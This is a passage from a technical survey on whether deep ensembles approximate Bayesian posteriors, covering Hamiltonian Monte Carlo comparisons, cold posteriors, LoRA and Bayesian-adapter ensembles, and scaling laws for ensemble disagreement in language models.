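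The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong, even if the computation is perfect. Suppose a statistician uses the prior $N(0,1)$, as in the one-parameter example, but across problems $\theta$ actually follows $N(0,9)$. After an observation $y$, the posterior is $N(y/2, \tfrac12)$, and its central 90% interval extends 1.16 either side of $y/2$. The true values have a standard deviation of 1.58 around $y/2$, but the posterior implies 0.71, so only about 54% of the 90% intervals contain the true value. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave this dependence on a correct prior as one reason to look for a simpler alternative, since people often choose priors for convenience.

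The model family can also be wrong. Suppose it contains only two models, one that always gives an event 20% and one that always gives it 80%, with equal prior probabilities, while the true frequency is 45%. After 100 observations with 45 events, the posterior favours the 20% model by $4^{10}$, about a million to one. The Bayesian prediction is then 20%, which is 25 percentage points too low, and further data only strengthen the preference for the 20% model. Equal weighting, which did harm in the two-mode example, happens to help here, because it gives a prediction of 50%, only 5 points too high.

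Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued from such cases that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the family is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and may do better when none of them is true. Wilson and Izmailov agree that some ensembles work this way, but say that deep ensembles do not, because their members are all attempts to fit the same model. If no model in the family is true, they propose using a very flexible family instead, such as a large neural network, with a prior that favours plausible functions.

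A prediction can also be calibrated without being Bayesian. Always forecasting an event's overall frequency gives calibrated predictions without a posterior, and recalibrating a model's outputs can do the same. Deep ensembles may also be well calibrated for some reason other than approximating the posterior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite work by Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble gave equally good uncertainty estimates. Calibration error is therefore not evidence of whether an ensemble approximates the posterior. To find out, researchers have to compare the ensemble with the posterior itself, which they can do only when the network is small enough, or their computing budget large enough, to sample from the posterior almost exactly.

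## Ensembles tested against the exact posterior

To compare an ensemble with the posterior, researchers need a method that samples from the posterior reliably, however much compute it takes. They usually use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). If HMC runs for long enough, its samples have the right spread around each mode and the right proportion in each mode, either of which a deep ensemble can get wrong.

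### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats a parameter setting as the position of a ball on a landscape. The height of the landscape is the energy

$$U(\theta) = -\ln p(D \mid \theta) - \ln p(\theta),$$

so probable settings lie in the valleys. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Give the ball a random push, a momentum $m$ drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. Let it roll without friction for a fixed time. A computer follows the motion in many small steps, each of which uses the gradient of $U$ over the whole training set.
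3. Compare the total energy $H = U(\theta) + \tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise stay at the old one.

A perfect simulation would conserve $H$ and accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors from simulating the motion in finite steps.

In the one-parameter example, where the posterior is $N(1,\tfrac12)$, the energy is $(\theta-1)^2$ plus a constant, and the ball swings back and forth around 1. After a quarter of a full swing it is at

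$$\theta = 1 + \frac{m}{\sqrt2},$$

wherever it started. A push of 0.5 takes it to 1.35. Since $m$ follows $N(0,1)$, the new position follows $N(1,\tfrac12)$, which is exactly the posterior. Gradient descent would have stopped at 1 every time.

A neural network has no such formula, and the simulation takes a great deal of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran it on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. They used a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a recurrent network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 gradient steps and about an hour. They ran three separate chains of samples, discarded the first 50 samples from each and kept the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as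 60 million passes over the training data, while the deep ensemble of 50 networks they compared it with took 25,000.

HMC is exact only in the limit, and no test can prove that a finite run has found every important region. Izmailov and colleagues therefore checked whether pooling the chains gave more varied predictions than a single chain. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, pooling made almost no difference. Some parameters still differed greatly between chains, so the chains had not fully explored the parameter space. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues note in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) that later researchers have questioned whether the chains cover the true posterior.

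### How close ensembles come

Izmailov and colleagues compared each method's predictions with HMC's in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images on which both methods choose the same class. Total variation compares the full probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_y \big|\hat p(y\mid x_i) - p(y\mid x_i)\big| ,$$

where $\hat p$ is HMC's prediction and $p$ the other method's. If HMC gives two classes 70% and 30% and an ensemble gives them 60% and 40%, the total variation for that image is 0.1.

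The comparison included stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method related to HMC that takes less computation and adds random noise to ordinary training steps. SGLD computes gradients on small batches and skips the acceptance step, so it samples from a distorted posterior. A refined version adds momentum and a step size that rises and falls in cycles. The variational method fits a separate normal distribution to every parameter.

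| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Refined SGLD | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
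| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

The deep ensemble was about as close to HMC as SGLD was, and closer than variational inference, although its inventors called it non-Bayesian and SGLD was designed to sample from the posterior. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble was closer than SGLD in total variation according to the paper's text, but SGLD was slightly closer according to the paper's figures.

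The ensemble's predictions still differed from HMC's. HMC chains differ from one another by 0.074, which is roughly the best score any method could expect. Averaging 50 networks closed about two-thirds of the gap between a single network's 0.190 and that level. The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because two classifiers that are each right on almost nine images in ten must agree on at least 78% of them. The comparison also used a prior fixed in advance, so it does not test the claim by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues that ensembles average exactly over a posterior with a learned prior.

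HMC had higher accuracy and a better log score than the deep ensemble on both the images and the reviews, but it was not better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, HMC was somewhat underconfident. The ensemble and variational inference had the best calibration there, even though variational inference was among the methods furthest from the posterior.

The HMC samples also show how averaging the predictions of very overconfident networks produces well-calibrated probabilities. For some test images, one sampled network gave the right class a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0.

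### The posterior on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Many researchers had expected Bayesian averaging to help most when test data differ from the training data, as these images do. At high levels of corruption, even a single conventionally trained network did better than 720 posterior samples. The refined version of SGLD was closer to HMC than plain SGLD was, and it was also less accurate on these images.

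Their explanation is that each individual sample fits the training data less well than a conventionally trained network does. Training looks for weights with low loss, but most of the posterior's probability lies where the loss is higher. Averaging the samples' predictions more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a conventionally trained network had an accuracy near 60% under strong noise, while a single HMC sample had about 20%.

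These results are consistent with the theorem that an exact Bayesian prediction is calibrated when its assumptions hold, because corrupted images break the assumption that test data come from the same process as training data. But they undermine the use of robustness as evidence that a method approximates the posterior well. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that an approximate method may do well on corrupted images because it approximates the posterior poorly. HMC did slightly better than the ensemble at recognising that an image came from another dataset, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 when the other images were house numbers.

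### The dispute over cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the exact posterior predicts badly even on ordinary test data. They sampled from a family of distributions,

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto e^{-U(\theta)/T},$$

in which $T = 1$ gives the Bayesian posterior and a lower temperature gives a sharper, "cold" one. Setting $T$ to 1/10 has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. In the one-parameter example, it shrinks the variance from 0.5 to 0.05. As $T$ approaches zero, only the best-fitting settings remain, so a deep ensemble, whose members have no width, resembles a very cold posterior.

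For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the posterior at temperature $T = 1$ predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network. Temperatures below 1/10 improved accuracy, log loss, Brier score and ECE. On IMDB reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues questioned whether better approximations to the true posterior would be useful if that posterior predicted poorly.

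Izmailov and colleagues found no such problem with HMC. On IMDB, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log score of the temperatures they tried, although colder posteriors had slightly lower ECE. They traced most of the effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. When they ran the earlier study's code, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation, but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without. One plausible reason is that the altered copies supply evidence that the likelihood does not count, and a lower temperature partly makes up for this.

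Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) offer another explanation in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. Common priors imply that many training labels are unreliable, but the labels in MNIST and CIFAR are of high quality, so a colder posterior may express what researchers really believe about such data. They show that for Gaussian process regression, a simpler class of models, every positive temperature corresponds to a valid posterior under some modified prior, though classification has no such direct equivalence.

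Mistaken assumptions about label noise are probably not the whole cause, because cooling did harm in the runs without augmentation, where the labels were equally clean. But the dispute is narrower than it first appeared, since the posterior at $T = 1$ can predict very well on familiar data and cooling can still help when the likelihood gives the evidence the wrong weight. Cooling also restored HMC's robustness to noise in the MNIST experiment.

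### How often training reaches each function

HMC comparisons concern averaged predictions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) looked in more detail, asking whether the frequency with which training reaches each possible function matches that function's posterior probability. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is ordinary training on small random batches. They defined a function by its answers on a small test set, so two networks with different parameters but identical answers count as the same function.

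In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They trained it on 10,000 images until it made no training errors, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They repeated this a million times and counted how often each set of labels appeared.

The posterior probability of a function $f$ that fits the training set $S$ is its share of the prior:

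$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that a network with random parameters computes $f$. Waiting for random networks to fit 10,000 images by chance would take forever, so the researchers used a Gaussian process. Each output of a very wide random network is a sum of many small random contributions. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, with covariances $K$ that depend on the network's design. With training labels $y$ coded as 1 and −1 and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the outputs for the test images $E$ are then normal with

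$$\text{mean } K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{covariance } K_{EE} - K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{SE}.$$

For one training image labelled 1 and one test image, with prior variances of 1, a covariance of 0.8 and no noise, the test output follows $N(0.8, 0.36)$. The output is positive, which gives the test image the label 1, in 91% of posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues drew a million such samples for all 100 test images together.

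About $10^{30}$ labellings of the test images were possible. The same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. For each of these labellings, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The researchers found similar correlations with other training algorithms, with images of clothing and with film reviews.

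They explain the match by differences in volume. Some functions occupy far more of the parameter space than others, so a random start is also far more likely to lead to them. This weakens the objection by Wild and colleagues that an ensemble weights each minimum by the size of its basin of attraction, since that size may roughly correspond to the posterior probability.

However, a factor of ten is a coarse measure of agreement. In the earlier two-mode example, the ensemble's weights differ from the posterior's by factors of 1.8 and 5. These differences would count as close agreement in this experiment, but they move the prediction from 0.26 to 0.5.

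Batch size also affects the results of training, but not the posterior. With the Adam optimiser and a different loss function, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. The match between SGD and the posterior became much weaker when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. SGD's error was then 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. The match seems to depend on clean data that strongly favour a few simple functions.

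### Adding width to each member

If an ensemble lacks only the width around each mode, adding that width should bring it closer to the posterior and improve its predictions. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two image datasets, a set of film-review sentences and a set of molecules. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members. One way they added width was SWAG, the method behind MultiSWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the parameters that a network passes through during further training. Another was a Laplace approximation, applied only to the last layer, which estimates the width from the curvature at the mode.

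The table gives the average rank among five methods by log score on familiar data, where 1 is best.

| Members | Plain ensemble | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Width clearly helped a single network, but among ensembles of ten or more members, plain ones had the best average rank, and also the best average rank for ECE. On the molecules, though, some of the wider ensembles kept a marginal lead. Wider ensembles were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar data, but the large ones made worse predictions on familiar data.

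Two further tests suggest that the width itself is the problem. Shrinking the fitted distributions almost always improved the log score on the image data. When the researchers moved each member to the centre of its SWAG distribution without adding width, ensembles of 20 had an average rank of 2.6, better than the 3.1 of full SWAG.

The true local structure may still be useful. SWAG and the Laplace approximation are crude, and HMC, which captures the structure far more accurately, beat a deep ensemble of 50. The researchers also tuned each member's width separately, which lowered its confidence before averaging lowered it further. They tried learning unequal weights for the members of the image ensembles too, but the best weights were almost exactly equal. That suggests equal weighting sacrificed little predictive performance there, though weights chosen for prediction need not match the posterior's.

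### Whether a larger network would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether disagreement among members contributes anything special. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by $U(p) = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then has two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(y)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

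If one member gives a class 90% and another gives it 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. Their pooled prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.08. When the loss is the Brier score summed over classes, the disagreement also equals the ensemble spread, which is the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction.

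The usual argument for ensembles is that their members disagree more on unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues confirmed this for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images for which the individual networks' average uncertainty was the same, the amount of disagreement was nearly identical. Disagreement rose on unfamiliar data because the individual networks were less certain, so it added little to what their own uncertainty already indicated.

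They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had a similar Brier score. The ensemble improved over a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images as the wider network did. The relationship between performance on familiar and shifted data was also the same for ensembles as for single networks. Ensembles remain a convenient way to improve accuracy and uncertainty estimates, but these results mean that a fair test must compare an ensemble with a stronger single model than its members. Researchers have since made this comparison with language models.

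### What small networks can show about language models

Nobody can repeat the HMC comparison on a large language model. If one sample needed the same 70,248 gradients over the full training data, it would take that many passes over the pretraining text, and developers often make only one or a few passes. The results from small networks are most useful as counterexamples to general claims about neural networks. They show that an accurate posterior can predict poorly on shifted data and that a method can be well calibrated while approximating the posterior badly, though larger networks may behave differently.

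The measured distances are much less likely to carry over. A sentence has many reasonable continuations, unlike an image of a cat, which has one right label, and Mingard and colleagues' match weakened when labels became noisy. Their networks also fitted every training example, which a language model does not do with its pretraining text. The only text task was classifying reviews as positive or negative. For this, Jordahn and colleagues trained a small version of BERT, an early language model, from scratch because pretraining every copy would have required too much computation. The members of a LoRA ensemble, by contrast, share one pretrained network. They start with the same knowledge and the same gaps, so they may disagree less than networks trained separately from random starts.

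## Ensembles of language models

A deep ensemble of language models requires several full pretraining runs, and every network must then run for each answer. Developers rarely build one, and the public exceptions are mostly research models. Pythia has up to ten runs per size that differ only in their random seed, but these cover just the models with 14 million to 405 million parameters. Delphi has three runs at each of eleven sizes, up to 9.7 billion parameters.

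To save compute, researchers use substitutes for an ensemble of separately trained models. A LoRA ensemble trains several small sets of added weights on one frozen network. A Bayesian adapter learns a probability distribution over the added weights instead of a single set of values. Late branching trains one network part of the way, then continues from that point several times with the remaining data in different orders. All of these methods share some training between members, so the members may also share errors.

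### Samples of answers and samples of models

Drawing many answers from one model is cheaper still, but the answers are not samples from a posterior over models. Answer sampling keeps the parameters fixed at their trained values $\hat\theta$, while posterior sampling draws new parameters each time:

$$y_i \sim p(y \mid x, \hat\theta) \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \theta_s \sim p(\theta \mid D),\;\; y_s \sim p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

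As the number of samples from one model grows, the share of each answer converges to the probability that the model assigns to it, but the samples don't show what another plausible model would have answered.

Suppose the Bayesian model average assigns a probability of 70% to an answer. Every plausible network might give it 70%, or 70% of the networks might give it 100% while the other 30% give 100% to something else. A hundred samples from one network would contain the answer about 70 times in the first case, and either 100 times or never in the second. Only comparing several networks would reveal that they disagree.

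Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* that a single network's entropy cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Sampled answers have the same limit, because they reveal only the ignorance already reflected in the network's probabilities.

### LoRA ensembles and Bayesian adapters

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

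$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{in}}} .$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank $r$ of 8, an adapter has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Ten adapters therefore take little memory, but each still needs its own run through the network to make a prediction.

Adapters that learn from the same data can become almost identical. Riaz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five adapters on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with each adapter learning from the solutions of all five. In pilot runs, the adapters began responding to the same input directions within two to three passes, and their disagreement nearly vanished. Adding a reward for using different directions raised the disagreement by three to four orders of magnitude. The researchers used disagreement to steer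 a search for better solutions to mathematical problems, and the best result improved on three of four problems. Disagreement may be useful for a search if it points to unexplored areas, but calibration also requires the right amount of disagreement, which a reward for being different does not ensure.

Bayesian adapters try to learn the right amount of variation. Some methods estimate the width of the posterior around a finished adapter with a Laplace approximation. Others, such as BLoB, learn a mean and a variance for the adapter's parameters during fine-tuning. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, instead randomise which parts of the adapter are active. They write the addition as

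$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j, \qquad z_j \in \{0,1\},$$

where $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j$ a row of $A$. Training learns the probability that each $z_j$ is 1, by minimising the expected log loss plus a penalty for departing from a prior. At rank 8 there are $2^8 = 256$ possible additions to each matrix. The method draws ten sets of switches and averages the resulting predictions.

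*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random. A small matrix of random variables controls the distribution of each, and every draw produces a different adapter. If the distribution shrinks to a point, the method reduces to an ordinary LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA adds about 420,000 parameters and increases training time by about 20%. On models with 7 billion to 30 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues report reductions of up to 84% in expected calibration error and up to 76% in log loss, with accuracy close to that of other methods.

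These are the largest reductions, not typical ones, and part of the benefit may come from undoing overconfidence caused by fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues note that fine-tuning on small datasets tends to make models overconfident. An 84% reduction would lower an error of 0.25 to 0.04, which might only restore the calibration the model had before fine-tuning. The approximate posterior also covers only the adapter and treats $W_0$ as known, so it leaves out all uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

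### When no single adapter fits the data

Post-training data often contain conflicting examples, such as requests that some annotators would refuse and others would answer. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) argues that neither ordinary ensembles nor Bayesian posteriors handle this well. The members of an ordinary ensemble are not coordinated as samples from a posterior. A Bayesian posterior weights each parameter setting by its fit to all the data, so it favours one compromise even if several specialists would predict better together.

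Their method trains a distribution $Q$ over adapters with the loss

$$\ell_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \int p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, dQ(\theta), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1,$$

plus a penalty for departing from the prior. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average log loss of the individual adapters, as in standard variational inference. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the log loss of their pooled prediction. In between, each training example has more influence on the adapters that already explain it well, which encourages them to specialise.

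The earlier example of a misspecified family had one model that always gives an event 20% and another that always gives it 80%. The true frequency was 45%, and the Bayesian posterior settled on the 20% model. Minimising the loss of the pooled prediction, with no penalty from the prior, instead puts 58% of the weight on the first model and 42% on the second, which gives a prediction of 45%. The two models continue to disagree however much data arrives, because their disagreement compensates for the lack of a single model that predicts 45%. Only a better family of models would remove the disagreement.

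### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure how much of a language model's error shows up as disagreement. Let $p_x$ be the true distribution of the next token after context $x$. The average log loss of a model $q$ is

$$L(q) = E + \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}(p_X \Vert q_X),$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the reducible loss. For a calibrated model it equals the epistemic uncertainty in the decomposition given earlier.

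The researchers checked whether base models are calibrated on the next token. In 23 Pythia and Qwen models, the expected calibration error for the most probable token was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. In each of 45 public models, a simple correction to the top token's probability lowered log loss by less than 0.05%, and more flexible corrections lowered it by less than 0.34%. These small gains do not prove that little miscalibration remains, since another correction might lower log loss further.

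Now take several models with average loss $\bar L$, and let $L_{\text{pool}}$ be the loss of their pooled prediction. Adding and subtracting $L_{\text{pool}}$ gives

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{average reducible loss}} = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{ensemble spread}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{error left after pooling}} .$$

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and the remaining error the invisible part. They mostly use geometric pooling, which averages the logarithms of the $S$ members' probabilities and rescales the result:

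$$q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac1S \sum_s \ln q_s(y)\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \exp\Big(\frac1S \sum_s \ln q_s(y)\Big).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln q_{\text{pool}}(y) = \frac1S\sum_s \big(-\ln q_s(y)\big) + \ln Z .$$

Pooling therefore lowers the loss by $-\ln Z$ whichever token comes next. The spread depends only on the predictions, so it does not measure how far the pooled prediction is from the truth.

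Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 90% and 50%. Their geometric pool gives it 75%, and the spread is 0.112. The table shows the error for two possible true probabilities.

| True probability | Average reducible loss | Ensemble spread | Error left after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.054 |
| 20% | 0.778 | 0.112 | 0.666 |

The models and their disagreement are the same in both rows, but the error left after pooling is twelve times as large in the second.

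Some of the error left after pooling the members' predictions comes from the networks' limited size. Disagreement between networks would not reveal this error, even if they were sampled from an exact posterior over networks of that size. The remaining error also includes mistakes that all members learn from the same data.

### How the two parts change with size

The study covers 72 comparisons among public models and a new family of small models that process text one byte at a time. Some ensembles contain runs that differ only in their random seed. Others pair related releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size. The largest pair is DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, with 671 billion parameters each, but the two models share their early training. The main tests use web pages collected in August 2026 to make it less likely that the models had seen the text in training.

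Both parts of the error fall approximately as a power of the number of parameters $N$, the spread as $N^{-\gamma}$ and the error left after pooling as $N^{-\alpha}$. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the adapter loss above.

| Model family | Spread, $\gamma$ | Left after pooling, $\alpha$ | Fall in spread with 10 times the parameters | Fall in remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 37% | 48% |
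| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.118 | 0.276 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 37% | 53% |
| Byte-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 17% | 32% |

Larger models disagree less, but the error that disagreement doesn't capture falls faster in every family, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the total error. The exact exponents are uncertain because Pythia's spread exponent drops from 0.200 to 0.138 if the fit includes its two smallest sizes, and because training data grew along with model size in some families.

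The slow decline in disagreement may come from tokens that are hard to predict. In the Pythia models, disagreement fell quickly with model size on easy tokens and slowly on hard ones, so hard tokens made up a growing share of the total. In the byte-level models, disagreement hardly changed once training had reached 25 bytes of text per parameter. In most families, it also changed little with context length after an initial drop.

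In a regular statistical model, by contrast, the posterior variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind that result. The byte-level finding also fits the theorem by Wild and colleagues that an ensemble need not narrow as data accumulate.

Disagreement between models can also help identify the contexts where a model's predictions could improve most. Comparing the models with a stronger reference model gave an estimate of the reducible loss in each context. In the largest Delphi ensemble, disagreement explained 35% of the variation in this estimate, while one model's entropy explained 12%. For the largest Qwen pair, the figures were 54% and 10%. In the small byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The estimates depend on the reference model, which can also be wrong, and the Qwen reference came from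 the same family as the models compared with it.

### The unknown loss floor

The share of error that appears as disagreement depends on $E$, which nobody can observe directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by fitting their power laws to five public model families, with $E$ as a common floor. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss they measured, that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, because the floor cannot be higher than a loss a model has already achieved.

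The table applies different floors to their measurements of the smallest and largest Delphi models.

| Assumed floor $E$ | Share visible as disagreement, 447 million parameters | Share visible, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share rises with size if the floor $E$ is anywhere in the plausible range, but falls if $E$ is zero. Setting $E$ too low counts some irreducible loss as remaining error. That part never shrinks, so the remaining error seems to fall more slowly than it does. For the public families, the trend reverses at floors between 0.14 and 0.20, below the plausible range. The range comes from a fit that assumes power laws, so it is not independent evidence for them.

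Even with the highest floor, more than 85% of the error in the largest Delphi models does not show up as disagreement between members. These shares are also corrected to estimate the spread of an unlimited number of members, and three actual members show about two-thirds of that spread. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters with the central floor, the visible share would be between 13% and 33%, depending on the model family. The Qwen pairs have the highest share, and uncertainty about the floor alone gives them a range of 17% to 42%.

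The mathematical form of the laws is uncertain too. A single power law for the total reducible loss fits the data about as well as separate laws for its two parts. But the total can't keep falling faster than the spread forever, because the spread is part of the total and would eventually exceed it, so at least one of those laws must stop holding at larger sizes.

### How much diversity shared training removes

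Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the byte-level models, which have up to 170 million parameters, to measure the cost of late branching. They saved each model after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes of training per parameter and continued from each point with the remaining data in a new order. At 200 bytes per parameter, they compared the original model and its branch with two fully independent runs. If training branches after $b$ of $T$ bytes per parameter, the share of the independent runs' spread that is lost is approximately

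$$\text{lost share} = 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Branching saves compute because the shared part of training runs only once. With $S$ members and a shared fraction $f$, it saves $f(S-1)/S$ of the compute that independent training would use.

| Shared part of training | Spread lost | Training compute saved, 2 members | Training compute saved, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% | 9% |
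| 50% | 63% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% | 81% |

Branching halfway loses about 63% of the spread but saves only a quarter of the compute needed to train a pair. Most of the loss comes early, which suggests that the first part of training strongly influences which errors a model makes. The last row extrapolates beyond the tests, whose latest branch came after 62.5% of training. The formula also fails when the models share all their training, because it gives a loss of 86% instead of 100%. Each size had only one original run, so the formula needs testing on larger models and more runs.

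The researchers also froze the models at the latest branching point and trained two LoRA adapters on the remaining data. The adapters' spread was two to four times smaller than that of fully trained branches from the same point, or about 9% to 18% of the spread between independent runs on held-out text. Even adapters with a rank of half the network's width kept less than half the spread of full branches. The adapters used a different optimiser setup, so their low rank may not be the only cause. The experiment also continued pretraining, whereas most LoRA ensembles learn a new task, and their members may disagree more about what they have just learned.

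Rewarding branches for disagreement multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but it also made the individual branches worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit. In one case the spread rose by 12.9 thousandths of a bit per byte while the branches' average loss rose by 12.2, leaving a gain of 0.7. The extra disagreement came mostly from new errors and did little to expose existing ones.

### Several models or one larger model

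The money for an ensemble could also pay for a larger model. Suppose a single model's reducible loss falls with size as $aN^{-\eta}$ and the spread as $cN^{-\gamma}$. With the same training data and the same total number of parameters, $S$ pooled models beat one model of size $SN$ if

$$\underbrace{c\,(1 - 1/S)\,N^{-\gamma}}_{\text{gain from pooling}} \;>\; \underbrace{a\,(1 - S^{-\eta})\,N^{-\eta}}_{\text{gain from size}} .$$

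Since $\gamma$ is smaller than $\eta$, the gain from pooling shrinks more slowly than the gain from using a larger single model. If both laws continue to hold, the ensemble does better above some size, but estimates of that size are very imprecise. For two Pythia models compared with one twice as large, the estimate ranges from 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models trained on C4, compared at equal training compute instead of equal data, it ranges from 20 billion to 750 billion.

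Most of the ensembles tested on ordinary text still had a higher loss than the larger model, as Abe and colleagues found for image classifiers. One exception shows how much the comparison depends on the budget. A pair of DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a loss of 0.5594, compared with 0.5650 for a model with 759 million parameters trained on as much data as each member. A third model, with 598 million parameters and trained on more data, used almost the same training compute as the pair and also had a loss of 0.5594. The test is only approximate because the checkpoints came from different stages of their training schedules.

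Ensembles did better on specialised data, such as chess games, folk tunes and chemical formulas. The spread on these data was up to several times larger, and many ensembles beat a single model with the same budget. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also cite *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), who found that ensembles can beat larger models when training repeats the same data many times with carefully tuned regularisation.

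### Why disagreement shrinks in large networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible explanation for why larger networks disagree less. He begins with groups of networks. The disagreement among all the networks, measured as the information that a prediction gives about which network made it, splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;\text{network}) = I(Y;\text{group}) + I(Y;\text{network} \mid \text{group}).$$

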